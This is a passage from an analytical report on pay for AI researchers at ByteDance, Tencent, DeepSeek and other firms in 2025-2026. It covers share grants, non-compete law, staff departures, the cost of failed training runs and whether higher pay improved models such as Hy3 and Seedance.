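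That is far more months' salary than the three that an M rating usually brought at ByteDance, but the bonuses can't be compared without knowing the salaries. Seven months at a hypothetical salary of 25,000 yuan a month comes to 175,000 yuan, which is less than the 180,000 yuan from three months at 60,000 yuan. JD.com's bonuses also go to buyers and office staff across the company, so its announcement is a poor guide to what an AI researcher could earn there.

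Chip companies compete mostly with shares, which they distribute more widely than ByteDance does Doubao shares. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, released about 600,000 shares to 124 core employees, worth an average of 5.57 million yuan per employee, according to *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (Stan, 2026). It has also granted 5 million shares to 944 people, or 85.3% of its workforce, under a plan that runs to 2028. AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has a share plan for more than 97% of its staff.

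The most generous example in Stan's article is Zhongji InnoLight, which makes the optical parts that carry data between machines in data centres. It allocated 2.48 million shares to 99 key employees, who gained an average of more than 26 million yuan each. That average is higher than the figure Allen gives for a core DeepSeek researcher, and the shares went to far more people than the 10 to 20 at a large AI company who are said to earn over 10 million yuan.

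The comparison makes InnoLight look somewhat better than it should, because gains on shares depend on how the stock market has moved since the company granted them. But these companies are listed, so employees can look up the price of their shares. The awards also have conditions, and Cambricon has tied one incentive plan to a revenue target of about $14.8 billion. Stan's article is less reliable on the internet companies. In August 2026, Stan was still reporting that ByteDance and Tencent had offered pay increases "of up to 150%".

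Wang also noted, alongside the report about Guo, that UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, offered $18 million for an AI scientist. At the exchange rate Wang used, that is about 122 million yuan, more than the disputed figure for Guo. An offer that large also brings a company publicity, whether or not anyone accepts it.

Start-ups used to pay less cash than large companies and make up the difference with options. Allen said that AI start-ups now match and often exceed large companies' cash pay, because they need only a dozen or so core people and have raised plenty of money. Founding a company can bring far more. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and raised several hundred million dollars at a $2 billion valuation before having a product, according to 万. A founder who kept 30% of such a company would hold $600 million on paper, about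 40 times the yearly sum reported for Guo.

### The American benchmark

ByteDance has promised pay that leads its top-tier peers in every market, and in the United States that standard is very high. After Meta formed its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, Wired reported Meta packages of up to $300 million over four years. That averages $75 million a year, about five times the figure for Guo. Bloomberg reported a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models.

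Meta disputed these figures, much as ByteDance and Tencent disputed theirs. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the statements about $300 million were false and that others had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that a small number of leadership roles did "command a premium".

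Accounts differ on what the most often repeated figure, $100 million, covers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of that size. Bosworth said it was the total compensation offered to some new hires. Wired then reported, without naming a source, that it was the total pay for the first year of larger contracts. If a four-year contract pays $100 million in total, it averages $25 million a year, less than twice the figure for Guo. If $100 million is the first year's pay alone, it is nearly seven times Guo's figure.

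Meta's conditions also resemble ByteDance's. Its recruits get a signing bonus, a salary and stock. The stock usually depends on performance and may take more than four years to vest, and Meta may also vary the payout according to its share price. Unlike ByteDance's shares, Meta's trade on an exchange.

OpenAI responded to Meta's recruiting by "recalibrating" its own pay. According to The Information, its stock compensation had already reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times the year before. A report by the Chinese broker CITIC Securities, cited by 饶, puts that amount at 119% of OpenAI's revenue. These figures for Meta and OpenAI are at least a year old, so they are a better guide to what ByteDance and Tencent were competing against when they raised pay in December 2025 than to what American laboratories were paying by the end of 2026.

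## Why do the companies pay so much, and can they afford it?

The main economic argument for packages of 10 million yuan or more is that training a large AI model costs far more than employing any one researcher, and a bad decision can waste much of the training budget. Tencent counts pay as part of its AI investment. Its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) lists "recruiting top-tier AI talent" alongside better infrastructure.

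### What a few people know

Before a large training run, a team has to decide how much of the data should be code, mathematics or ordinary web pages, and which training method to use. It can't try every combination at full size, so it trains small models and estimates how the results will carry over to a big one. The model's error can also jump suddenly weeks into the run, and somebody must then decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or remove suspect data.

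Much of this knowledge, especially of what failed, stays with the people who did the work. According to 36Kr, a full experiment can cost tens or hundreds of millions of yuan, so few companies can let a newcomer learn by trial and error. One recruiter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the initial stage of training a model.

That is one person's estimate. Even if the true number were 400, the shortage would be hard to end quickly, because only a few companies have enough chips for people to gain the experience.

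### When does a hire pay for itself?

If a failed run costs 100 million yuan and the chance of failure is 30%, the expected loss is 30 million yuan. A recruit who lowers that chance to 20% cuts the expected loss by 10 million yuan, enough to cover a pay package of that size. If the company does two such runs a year, lowering the chance by five percentage points is enough.

The table shows how much a recruit would have to reduce a run's chance of failure to cover their annual pay, if the company does one run a year.

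| Yearly package | Failed run costs 30 million yuan | Failed run costs 100 million yuan | Failed run costs 300 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million yuan | 10 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 million yuan | 33 points | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 million yuan | Impossible | 100 points | 33 points |

Avoiding failures can therefore justify a package of 10 million yuan fairly easily, but not the 100 million rumoured for Yao Shunyu and Guo Daya. A package that large makes sense only if the person improves something bigger than one training run.

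The companies spend so much on equipment that a small improvement by one engineer can be worth a lot of money. Tencent's capital spending, mostly on computing equipment and data centres, reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). If one engineer made a tenth of that equipment 2% more productive, the gain would be worth about 163 million yuan.

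Skilled engineers are worth even more to a company that can't buy all the chips it wants. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that a new American rule limits the computing power that overseas data centres can supply to Chinese companies. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in November 2026 that the rule was affecting Hunyuan's training and that the next version would take longer. Tencent needs skilled engineers to make up part of the lost computing power by using its existing chips better.

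### Does one person make that much difference?

The example above credits the recruit with the whole reduction in risk, but large models are the work of big teams. If a company hires a training leader and two infrastructure engineers and the chance of failure falls by ten points, it can't use the same ten points to justify paying each of them 10 million yuan.

A fair estimate also compares the recruit with the person who would otherwise have done the job. If that person would have cut the chance of failure to 24%, the recruit lowers it by only four more points, worth 4 million yuan. A failed run also rarely wastes its full cost, because the team can stop early and will learn something from the failure. If the team usually stops a third of the way through, the original ten-point reduction is worth about 3.3 million yuan.

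But the example leaves out the money lost by being late. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or 165 million a day. If a better model ended those losses a day sooner, it would save more than the highest reported pay package. Managers who think this way won't haggle over a few million yuan, though they can't know in advance which recruit will produce that saving.

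The argument also assumes that the knowledge stays scarce. Once a recruit has told new colleagues which data mixtures failed, a second recruit from the same team has less to add. The old employer still has the knowledge but no longer has it exclusively. After enough people change jobs, most of the industry should know the same things, and companies should stop paying a premium for that knowledge.

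But the knowledge also goes out of date. Each larger model and each new type of chip brings new problems, so the people running the biggest experiments keep learning things that rivals don't know. Any particular secret is therefore likely to command a premium only briefly, but companies could keep paying extra for recent experience as long as the models keep changing.

### Matching offers and running two teams

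Matching a rival's offer to one researcher is usually cheaper than losing them. Suppose Tencent offers 8 million yuan a year to a ByteDance researcher who earns 4 million. Matching the offer costs ByteDance an extra 4 million a year. If it refuses, it may have to pay a replacement 8 million anyway, pay a recruiter's fee and lose months of work, while Tencent gains what the researcher knows.

But if 20 colleagues who also earn 4 million learn that an outside offer doubles their pay, they have good reason to get one too. Matching all 21 offers would cost an extra 84 million a year. Giving all 21 a 25% raise before any offers arrive would cost 21 million, though some of it would go to people who never meant to leave. ByteDance's December 2025 pay round resembles this second approach.

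A company can also reduce its risk of failure by having two teams work on the same problem. If each team has a 60% chance of success and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same data and make the same mistakes.

The two teams may also have to share chips. If each has a 45% chance of success with half the chips, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%, which is still better than one team with all the chips. If each has only a 35% chance, the combined chance is 58%, which is slightly worse, and the company pays twice as many people.

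Tencent had tried something like this by accident with its competing Hunyuan teams. Duplicate teams also add to the shortage. If ten companies each want two people per team who can lead pre-training, they need 20 of the 200 people the recruiter counted to staff one team each, and 40 to staff two.

### Do rivals only bid up each other's costs?

The companies could spend all this money and have no more researchers than before. Suppose two companies each employ 100 researchers at 2 million yuan a year. Each hires ten people from the other at double pay, then doubles everyone else's pay to prevent further losses. Both still have 100 researchers, but each now pays 400 million yuan a year instead of 200 million.

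Neither ByteDance nor Tencent can safely cut pay on its own, because if one went back to paying 2 million while the other paid 4 million, it would lose people to the other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because paying more is best for each company, but both would be better off if neither did it.

The money the companies lose goes to the researchers, and some moves create value. A person may be more useful in a new job, and a company that learns about a rival's failed experiment needn't repeat it. High pay can also increase the number of researchers in China by attracting people from abroad, as it may have done with Yao. The objection is strongest for moves between ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan, where someone may leave one Chinese model team to do much the same work at another. But Tencent started later and had more to learn from ByteDance's people than ByteDance had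 from Tencent's, so it could still benefit on balance.

### Can an employer stop a researcher from joining a rival?

Non-compete agreements give Chinese employers a cheaper option than matching an offer. An employee who signs one promises not to work for competitors for a time after leaving. The Employment Contract Law of 2008 allows such restrictions for up to two years, according to Freshfields' *Navigating China's evolving non-compete landscape*.

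An employer has to pay an employee who is bound by a non-compete agreement. The Shanghai government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) explains that if the contract sets no amount, the employee gets 30% of their average monthly salary over the previous 12 months, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. If the employer fails to pay for three months in a row, the employee can end the agreement.

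For a highly paid researcher, 30% of salary can be a small fraction of total pay. Suppose someone earns 3 million yuan a year, of which 1 million is salary. If bonus and equity don't count, the compensation is 300,000 yuan a year, a tenth of the old package. The employer could keep this person from working for rivals for two years for 600,000 yuan, though it would also go without the researcher's work.

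China's authorities set stricter limits on non-compete agreements in 2025. China Briefing's *Non-Compete Agreements in China* explains that, under a new interpretation from the Supreme People's Court, the scope, area and length of a restriction must fit the secrets the employee held. On 4 September the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published guidelines for employers. L&E Global's *Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security Issued the Compliance Guidelines* (2025) reports that employers should first identify their trade secrets and should not arbitrarily widen the group of people they restrict.

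China's non-compete guidelines are not legally binding, according to HSF Kramer's *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints*. Under them, employers should give reasons before restricting staff who have access to secrets but are not senior managers or senior technical staff. The guidelines also cover how much compensation a former employee should get, according to Morgan Lewis' *Noncompetes in China* (2025). In the last week of December 2025, just after ByteDance's pay email, Beijing and Shanghai published model cases that took a similar approach, according to Llinks Law Offices' *Llinks Corporate Compliance Legal Alert January 2026* (2026).

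These changes probably help ordinary programmers more than leading AI researchers. Someone who chose the data for a company's best model holds valuable secrets and probably counts as senior technical staff.

It is much less clear how often companies enforce non-competes against AI researchers. Freshfields describes enforcement under the older rules as inconsistent, but that applies to employees in general. Recent moves suggest that the agreements often fail to keep AI researchers away from rivals for long. Guo left DeepSeek and joined Seed in the same year, and 36Kr named four people who had moved from Seed to Tencent. A two-year restriction, if enforced, would have kept Guo from joining Seed until at least 2028. Guo may never have signed one, or DeepSeek may have chosen not to enforce it.

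These examples give a one-sided picture, because researchers who stay for fear of a non-compete don't make the news. Companies also have reasons not to sue, since they hire from each other and a reputation for taking former staff to court would put off recruits. Researchers who come from California, such as Yao, rarely face the problem, because that state's law voids most non-competes.

### What Tencent spends on its staff

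Tencent, which publishes its accounts, had 115,849 employees at the end of 2025, about 5% more than a year earlier. Staff costs rose by 16%, from 112.8 billion yuan to 130.7 billion, or about 1.13 million yuan per employee. Revenue grew by 14%, so staff costs stayed at about 17% of revenue.

Share-based pay, the accounting cost of the equity a company grants its staff, rose by 36% to 31.9 billion yuan. That total includes a one-off cost of 4 billion yuan that came from restructuring a commercial arrangement at an overseas subsidiary rather than from competition for talent. Without it, the increase was 19%.

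The most expensive researchers make up a very small part of total staff costs. If Tencent employed 20 specialists at 10 million yuan a year, 50 top graduates at 5 million and 500 ordinary model researchers at 2.5 million, they would cost 1.7 billion yuan in total. That is 1.3% of its staff costs in 2025 and less than 1% of its profit of 224.8 billion. Adding one person at 100 million would hardly change either percentage.

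The hiring drive is hard to see in the 2026 accounts too. In its interim results, Tencent (2026) reported staff costs of 64.5 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, slightly less than the 65 billion a year earlier. Tencent probably recorded the one-off cost in the first quarter of 2025, when share-based pay was unusually high. Without that cost, staff costs rose by about 6%.

The companies will also record part of the cost later, because they spread the expense of a share award over its vesting period. Tencent granted staff 20 million shares in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3 million a year earlier, and 9.2 million options, up from 6.7 million.

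Tencent's accounts show that its spending on research and development (R&D) is growing much faster than the part of it that goes on pay.

| Period | R&D spending | Staff costs within R&D | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70.7 billion yuan | 56.1 billion yuan | 79% |
| 2025 | 85.7 billion yuan | 63.6 billion yuan | 74% |
| First half of 2026 | 49.8 billion yuan | 32.7 billion yuan | 66% |

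R&D spending in the first half of 2026 was 10.7 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, but staff costs accounted for only 2.6 billion of the increase. Even if all 2.6 billion had gone to new recruits on 10 million yuan a year, it would have covered six months' pay for only about 500 of them.

### Chips are the bigger strain

Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on new AI products in 2025 and planned to at least double that in 2026, which it is very likely to do. Those products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and, judging by Tencent's results for that quarter, about 10 billion in the second. Tencent spent more than it lost, because the products also brought in revenue.

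Some of that revenue is growing quickly. In November 2026, Tencent put revenue from WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, at more than $500 million a year. 卫夕指北 points out that Tencent based this figure on a single week, around the launch of a new Hunyuan model and the end of a free offer. The figure also includes money that Tencent may have to pass on to the developers of other models that run in WorkBuddy.

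Equipment costs far more. Tencent's capital spending was 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The company had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June, but 13.7 billion more debt than cash at the end of September. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without advance payments for computing power, it would have been 16.9 billion.

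Tencent has been saving money elsewhere. It spent about HK$7 billion buying back its own shares in the third quarter, a third of what it spent a year earlier, and administrative costs other than R&D rose by only 2%. The pressure will continue because Tencent expects capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). If Tencent has to cut back, firing its most expensive researchers would save little. Employing all 200 of the recruiter's training leaders at 10 million yuan each would cost 2 billion yuan a year, about what Tencent spent on capital investment every two days in the third quarter.

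### What ByteDance can afford

ByteDance's reported revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 is the best available guide to what it can afford. If Seed's roughly 1,000 people cost an average of 10 million yuan each, which is surely too high, the total would be 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), or less than 1% of revenue.

Company-wide pay rises may cost nearly as much. Suppose ByteDance has 110,000 employees with an average salary of 500,000 yuan, for a wage bill of 55 billion yuan. If it previously spent a quarter of that on bonuses and 4% on raises, increasing the bonus budget by 35% and the raise budget by 150% would add about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. The Information reports that ByteDance has set aside $6 billion to buy back shares from investors, which would cover the increase about five times.

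ByteDance's revenue also has to cover its other costs, including large bills for chips. The company reportedly plans to grant its AI staff 300 million shares. This takes no cash at first, but ByteDance will need cash to buy the shares back when staff want to sell. If the share price has doubled by then, they will cost twice as much.

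## Did higher pay keep staff and improve the models?

Nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's Seed division in a year, and nearly 30 of them joined Tencent. Most of that year came before the December 2025 pay email, so these numbers cannot show whether the email helped ByteDance keep staff.

### Which year the count covers

KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* reported the count on 13 April 2026 and said it covered "the past year", or roughly April 2025 to April 2026. About eight of those months fell before the email and four after it. Later articles repeated the number but implied a later period. 任 wrote on 27 November 2026 that the 70 had left "over the past year", citing an earlier report by Jiemian, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) repeated this a few days later. Readers of either article could easily think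 that all 70 had left since the pay rises.

A total for the whole year fits very different accounts of what happened after the email:

| Departures after the email | Monthly rate before | Monthly rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7 | 3.5 |
| Stayed the same | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Doubled | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Each row adds up to 70. Even a separate count for the last four months would be hard to interpret, because ByteDance pays each year's bonus after the year ends. Staff who have already decided to leave have good reason to wait for the money, so a wave of spring resignations might have little to do with the new terms.

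Seed now has about 1,000 people, so 70 departures would be 7% of its staff. That is not a mass departure, although losing a few team leaders can do disproportionate harm.

Seed was losing such people well before the email. Seven core researchers had left in 2025 by 18 November, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025). The seventh, Qiao Siyuan, had joined from Google DeepMind early that year, after Wu Yonghui made the same move, and was at Meta by the end of the year, according to TMTPost (2025). Jiang Lu, who led research on video generation, went to Apple after less than two years. Losses like these may be partly why ByteDance promised a month later to pay as well as its top-tier peers in every market.

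Senior people kept leaving after the pay rises. Huang Wenhao, Seed's head of model evaluation, had left by the start of November 2026 and might found a company. Zhou Chang, a leader of the work on Seed's video model Seedance, may also have left. On 26 October, a person close to ByteDance responded to rumours of Zhou's resignation by saying that Zhou had not left, according to 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职* (2026). Five days later, 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) cited a report that Zhou had left to found a company in "physical AI" (AI for robots and other machines) with money from a leading dollar fund. ByteDance had not responded to that report. Both accounts could be true, because Zhou may have resigned but still been working out a notice period on 26 October.

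The people who stayed because of higher pay are much harder to count than those who left. Zeng Yan, who joined ByteDance as a graduate in 2021 and did key work on Seedance 2.0, took over more of Zhou's responsibilities during 2026. Rivals would surely have liked to hire her. If the pay rises or the Doubao shares helped keep her, ByteDance benefited, but a count of departures would not show it.

### Rivals, start-ups and machine makers

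任's article in the Chinese technology outlet Tech Planet also has the year's broadest tally, with more than 100 moves in senior AI posts at the large companies and the "six little tigers", a group of Chinese start-ups that build large models. 任 describes the tally as incomplete and doesn't break it down by company. ChinaTechNews reported this as more than 100 senior people "leaving leading internet firms", but the original also covers start-ups. A researcher's move from Seed to Tencent would also count, even though the large companies as a group would have lost nobody.

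The headhunter Allen told 任 that ByteDance's staff losses look worse than they are because its AI teams are so large. If 7% of the staff leave, a team of 1,000 loses 70 people and a team of 200 loses 14, and only the larger loss makes headlines. Allen deals with these companies all year, so this view deserves some weight, but it is an impression rather than a measurement of departure rates.

Many of those who moved went to rivals, especially Tencent's Hunyuan and ByteDance's Seed, so both teams gained senior people while losing others. A few people from Seed went to Alibaba, where they strengthened reinforcement learning and training infrastructure.

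Others founded companies, mostly in fields such as agents, robotics, drug discovery and programming tools, where they wouldn't have to compete with their old employers' general models. Qi Junyuan, who had run the desktop version of Doubao, raised several hundred million dollars from investors including HongShan and IDG for a company whose agent works across apps.

The third destination was older industry. Wu Tian, a vice-president of Baidu, left after nearly 20 years to run the AI institute at Sany, a heavy machinery maker. Less senior engineers went to carmakers and drug companies. One person in the industry told 任 that these employers care little about a model's ranking and want to know whether it works on a production line and cuts costs.

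These alternatives had been much scarcer a year earlier. In 2025, as start-ups cut back on general models, many of their technical staff moved to ByteDance and Tencent. In 2026, AI applications grew rapidly and investors began to back people from large companies soon after they resigned. ByteDance and Tencent were raising pay just as leaving became more attractive, so the raises could have persuaded many people to stay even if total departures increased.

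Pay rises also do little to keep researchers who want to start their own companies, even at a company with far more money to offer. On 5 August 2026 Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to found a company with three other leading researchers. According to 万's retelling of a report in Wired, Google tried hard to keep them, but they felt that a large company had too much inertia to make fundamental changes. Google then planned to invest in the new company and sell it cloud services.

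Tencent has taken a similar approach to researchers it doesn't employ. It invested $20 million in the company Lin Junyang founded after leaving Alibaba. The same money would pay one researcher 10 million yuan a year for about 14 years, but the investment gave Tencent a stake it might be able to sell.

### Tencent's merger and the exits around it

Tencent also lost senior people in the second half of 2026, most of whom worked on images and video. On 23 July it merged Hunyuan's language-model and multimodal departments, both set up in the first half of 2025, into one foundation-model department under Yao Shunyu. National Business Daily reported that the merger added images, video, speech and 3D objects to Yao's responsibilities. Tencent said it wanted the teams to work together more efficiently.

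On the same day, 钛媒体 relayed a report that Hu Han, who led Hunyuan's research on image understanding, had resigned. Hu already reported to Yao, who was reviewing the teams one by one. Zhong Zhao, who headed the image and video generation algorithms, left at about the same time. Bo Liefeng had run the multimodal department. In August, Yicai Global's source expected Bo's role to change and Tian Yonglong, Yao's former colleague at OpenAI, to take over in practice. Tian became head of multimodal models in September, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

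DoNews reported two more exits in November. Pang Tianyu, the reinforcement learning specialist Tencent had hired in January, had left (*消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职*, 2026). The next day, DoNews reported that Bo, most recently head of operations in the merged department, was going through Tencent's leaving procedure.

The table sets these exits beside the two from Seed.

| Who | Job | Joined | Exit reported | Reported next step |
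|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Han | Multimodal understanding, Hunyuan | Early 2025 | July 2026 | Start-up |
| Zhong Zhao | Image and video generation, Hunyuan | Not reported | August 2026 | Not reported |
| Zhou Chang | Video generation and robotics, Seed | About the end of 2024 | October 2026 | Start-up |
| Pang Tianyu | Multimodal reinforcement learning, Hunyuan | January 2026 | November 2026 | Probably a start-up |
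| Huang Wenhao | Model evaluation, Seed | August 2024 | November 2026 | Possibly a start-up |
| Bo Liefeng | Former head of multimodal models, Hunyuan | July 2025 | November 2026 | Not reported |

None of the six is reported to have joined a rival, and reports link four of them to start-ups. ByteDance and Tencent designed much of their pay to beat each other's offers, which would have done little to keep people who wanted to run their own companies.

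At least three of the six had also seen their jobs shrink or break up. Bo lost a department in the merger. Zhou's responsibilities narrowed in the second half of 2026 as Zeng's grew. Huang left soon after Seed gave part of its evaluation work to a new department, a move 凤凰网科技 described as one step in spreading evaluation across several teams. Higher pay does little to make up for a smaller job, especially for someone who could raise millions from investors. But the companies might also have given some of this work to others because they knew the managers were restless.

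Some of these exits may have suited Tencent. Yao, the new chief scientist, was merging two departments, needed only one person to lead the multimodal work, and preferred a former colleague. Pang's exit looks more like a failure, because Tencent had recruited Pang under the new approach and lost the investment within about nine months. Pang presumably gave up most of any equity in the package, so unvested shares were not enough to keep Pang at Tencent.

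### Why do people stay at DeepSeek and Moonshot?

Allen said that teams such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's are more stable than those of the large companies. The first core member of DeepSeek to leave and found a company did so only shortly before the article appeared in November 2026.

Wan, writing in August, presented DeepSeek as another company losing its stars. Besides Luo Fuli and Guo Daya, it had lost Wang Bingxuan, a main author of its first language model, to Tencent. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Allen was comparing DeepSeek with companies that lose more people, and was talking mainly about founders. DeepSeek's V4 report marks about 3% of its authors as departed, but this probably understates turnover, since anyone who left before work on V4 began would presumably not be listed.

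DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called team stability the company's biggest risk, and said money was "certainly not the problem". According to 万, Liang sets no performance targets and almost nobody works overtime, which is unusual in an industry known for "996", working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Assigned work takes about half the day, and researchers can spend the other half exploring their own ideas. Liang also says the company makes major decisions by consensus.

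Being smaller probably makes this easier. The V4 report has nearly 300 authors, while Seed has about 1,000 people, who have to share chips among more competing projects. Zeng Yan had to campaign for computing power to train a larger video model before Wu and Zhou backed the plan. Seed's groups also cooperated poorly when Wu arrived in 2025. These are signs of friction, but they don't prove that bureaucracy drives people out. Any lab with limited chips has to refuse some experiments, and Seed Edge, ByteDance's unit for long-range research, already gives its staff a similar freedom from targets.

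Equity also matters, because a young company's shares can grow far more than ByteDance's, and DeepSeek grants its staff options. For ordinary ByteDance shares to rise tenfold, the company's valuation would have to go from $400 billion to $4 trillion, about as much as the largest companies in the world, while a start-up worth $2 billion would only have to reach $20 billion. ByteDance introduced Doubao shares to try to offer its researchers potential growth closer to a start-up's.

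DeepSeek and Moonshot, which reportedly lose fewer people, also offer high pay. Allen estimates that many of their core staff could earn 10 million yuan a year, the same as Seed's. If researchers earn similar sums at all three, differences in how the companies treat them could plausibly explain why some teams keep more of their staff. But the claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot are more stable still depends mostly on one recruiter, and for Moonshot there is no other evidence.

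### Did the models get better?

ByteDance and Tencent both released better models in 2026, but ByteDance moved further ahead in video, where Tencent had hired several specialists.

Tencent released the image generator HunyuanImage-3.0 in September 2025 and the video model HunyuanVideo-1.5 in November. By 19 August 2026 it had released no new multimodal model since, according to Yicai Global, while ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 and then Seedance 2.5. Kuaishou's Kling and Alibaba had also made large advances.

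The main advance was in sound. HunyuanVideo-1.5 can't generate a video with matching audio from a single prompt, so users have to add the sound separately and fit it to the finished video. This is particularly difficult for speech, because viewers notice at once when lip movements don't match the words. The newer models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Kling generate picture and sound together, so they can adjust each to fit the other.

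Tencent's recruits may not have had time to change this. Tian arrived only in July, and a team has to prepare data and run small experiments before it can train a large video model. Tencent also hired a senior researcher who had recently left Kling, but for its games business, not Hunyuan. Still, eight months after the reports of double pay, the hiring had not produced a video model that users could try.

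Although ByteDance was ahead of Tencent, a start-up's model, MiniMax's H3, came top of the overall video ranking published in October 2026 by SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests AI models, according to a headline on ITBear科技资讯. ByteDance's Seedance either ranked lower or did not take part. One ranking is weak evidence, since the order can change with the choice of prompts and judges, but it suggests that a much smaller employer can compete with Seed.

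Tencent has made more visible progress in language models. National Business Daily reported that Hy3, which Tencent formally launched in July 2026, was clearly stronger than other models of its size and matched leading models with two to five times as many parameters, but the newspaper cited no independent test. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and a model with more of them usually costs more to run. Matching much larger models would be a real achievement for a company short of chips, though it would not make Hy3 the best model available.

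The other figures in the same article measure use. A week after the launch, Hy3 was handling more than 68 times as many requests as its predecessor, Hy2, and 60% of the people who chose their own model in WorkBuddy chose Hy3. Tencent had built Hy3 into WorkBuddy, Yuanbao and several other products, so much of the increase in requests came from Tencent's decisions rather than users'. The 60% figure is better evidence, because those people could have picked another model. But price as well as quality affects that choice, and the figure covers only Tencent's own app.

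Seed's language models were still behind the best American ones in December 2026, by Zhu Wenjia's own account. ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, but TechNode said in August that the plan was at an early stage.

### New departments at Seed

Seed reorganised its model teams that same month. Two of the new departments, Work and Chat, split the last stage of training. Someone chatting wants a quick and pleasant reply, while an agent preparing a financial report may need to work for an hour, check its sums and stop when a file is missing. Separate teams can train models for each use with fewer compromises, but they may also duplicate work or compete for the same chips.

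In October 2026 Seed added a department for alignment, which means making AI systems follow human goals and safety requirements, and for preparing for new risks. Yan Lin heads it and reports to Wu, and its first members came from Seed's Responsible AI and Chat teams, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). They will work on keeping agents within the limits that users have authorised, and on the risk that advanced models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that Seed was recruiting ten researchers for the department in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. Ten posts are few compared with the 257 Seed openings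 that 虎嗅 had counted earlier that month, but they extend the competition for researchers to a field in which Chinese companies had rarely advertised. The promised computing power also helps to attract recruits, since safety researchers need it to test large models.

### How much of the improvement came from pay?

Hy3 is the model most likely to have improved because of higher pay. Tencent recruited Yao and a group of infrastructure engineers, some probably with very large offers, and within a year it had a stronger language model. National Business Daily credits Yao with speeding up Hunyuan's development.

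But Tencent also reorganised its teams and spent far more on equipment. If, for example, it went from 10,000 chips to 20,000 and better software raised their speed from 30% to 40% of the theoretical maximum, its useful computing power would rise from the equivalent of 3,000 chips at full speed to 8,000. The extra chips alone would have brought it to 6,000, and the better software alone to 4,000. Even the software gain would be a result of higher pay only if the engineers who wrote the software would not have joined for less money.

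The raises explain even less of Seedance 2.0. Zeng had been at ByteDance since 2021 and Zhou since about the end of 2024, so the company already employed two of the people most responsible for the model when it announced the raises. Zhou had been expensive to recruit, which suggests that high pay can help, but not that the December 2025 pay round did. The model also needed the computing power that Zeng had campaigned for.

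Alibaba and Kling improved their video models over the same months, which suggests that part of the progress would have come without the pay rises, as methods spread through the industry. A fairer test would compare similar teams with similar chips, where only some of the teams received more money. ByteDance might be able to roughly make that comparison using its own records, because it gave Doubao shares to Seed first and to other teams later.
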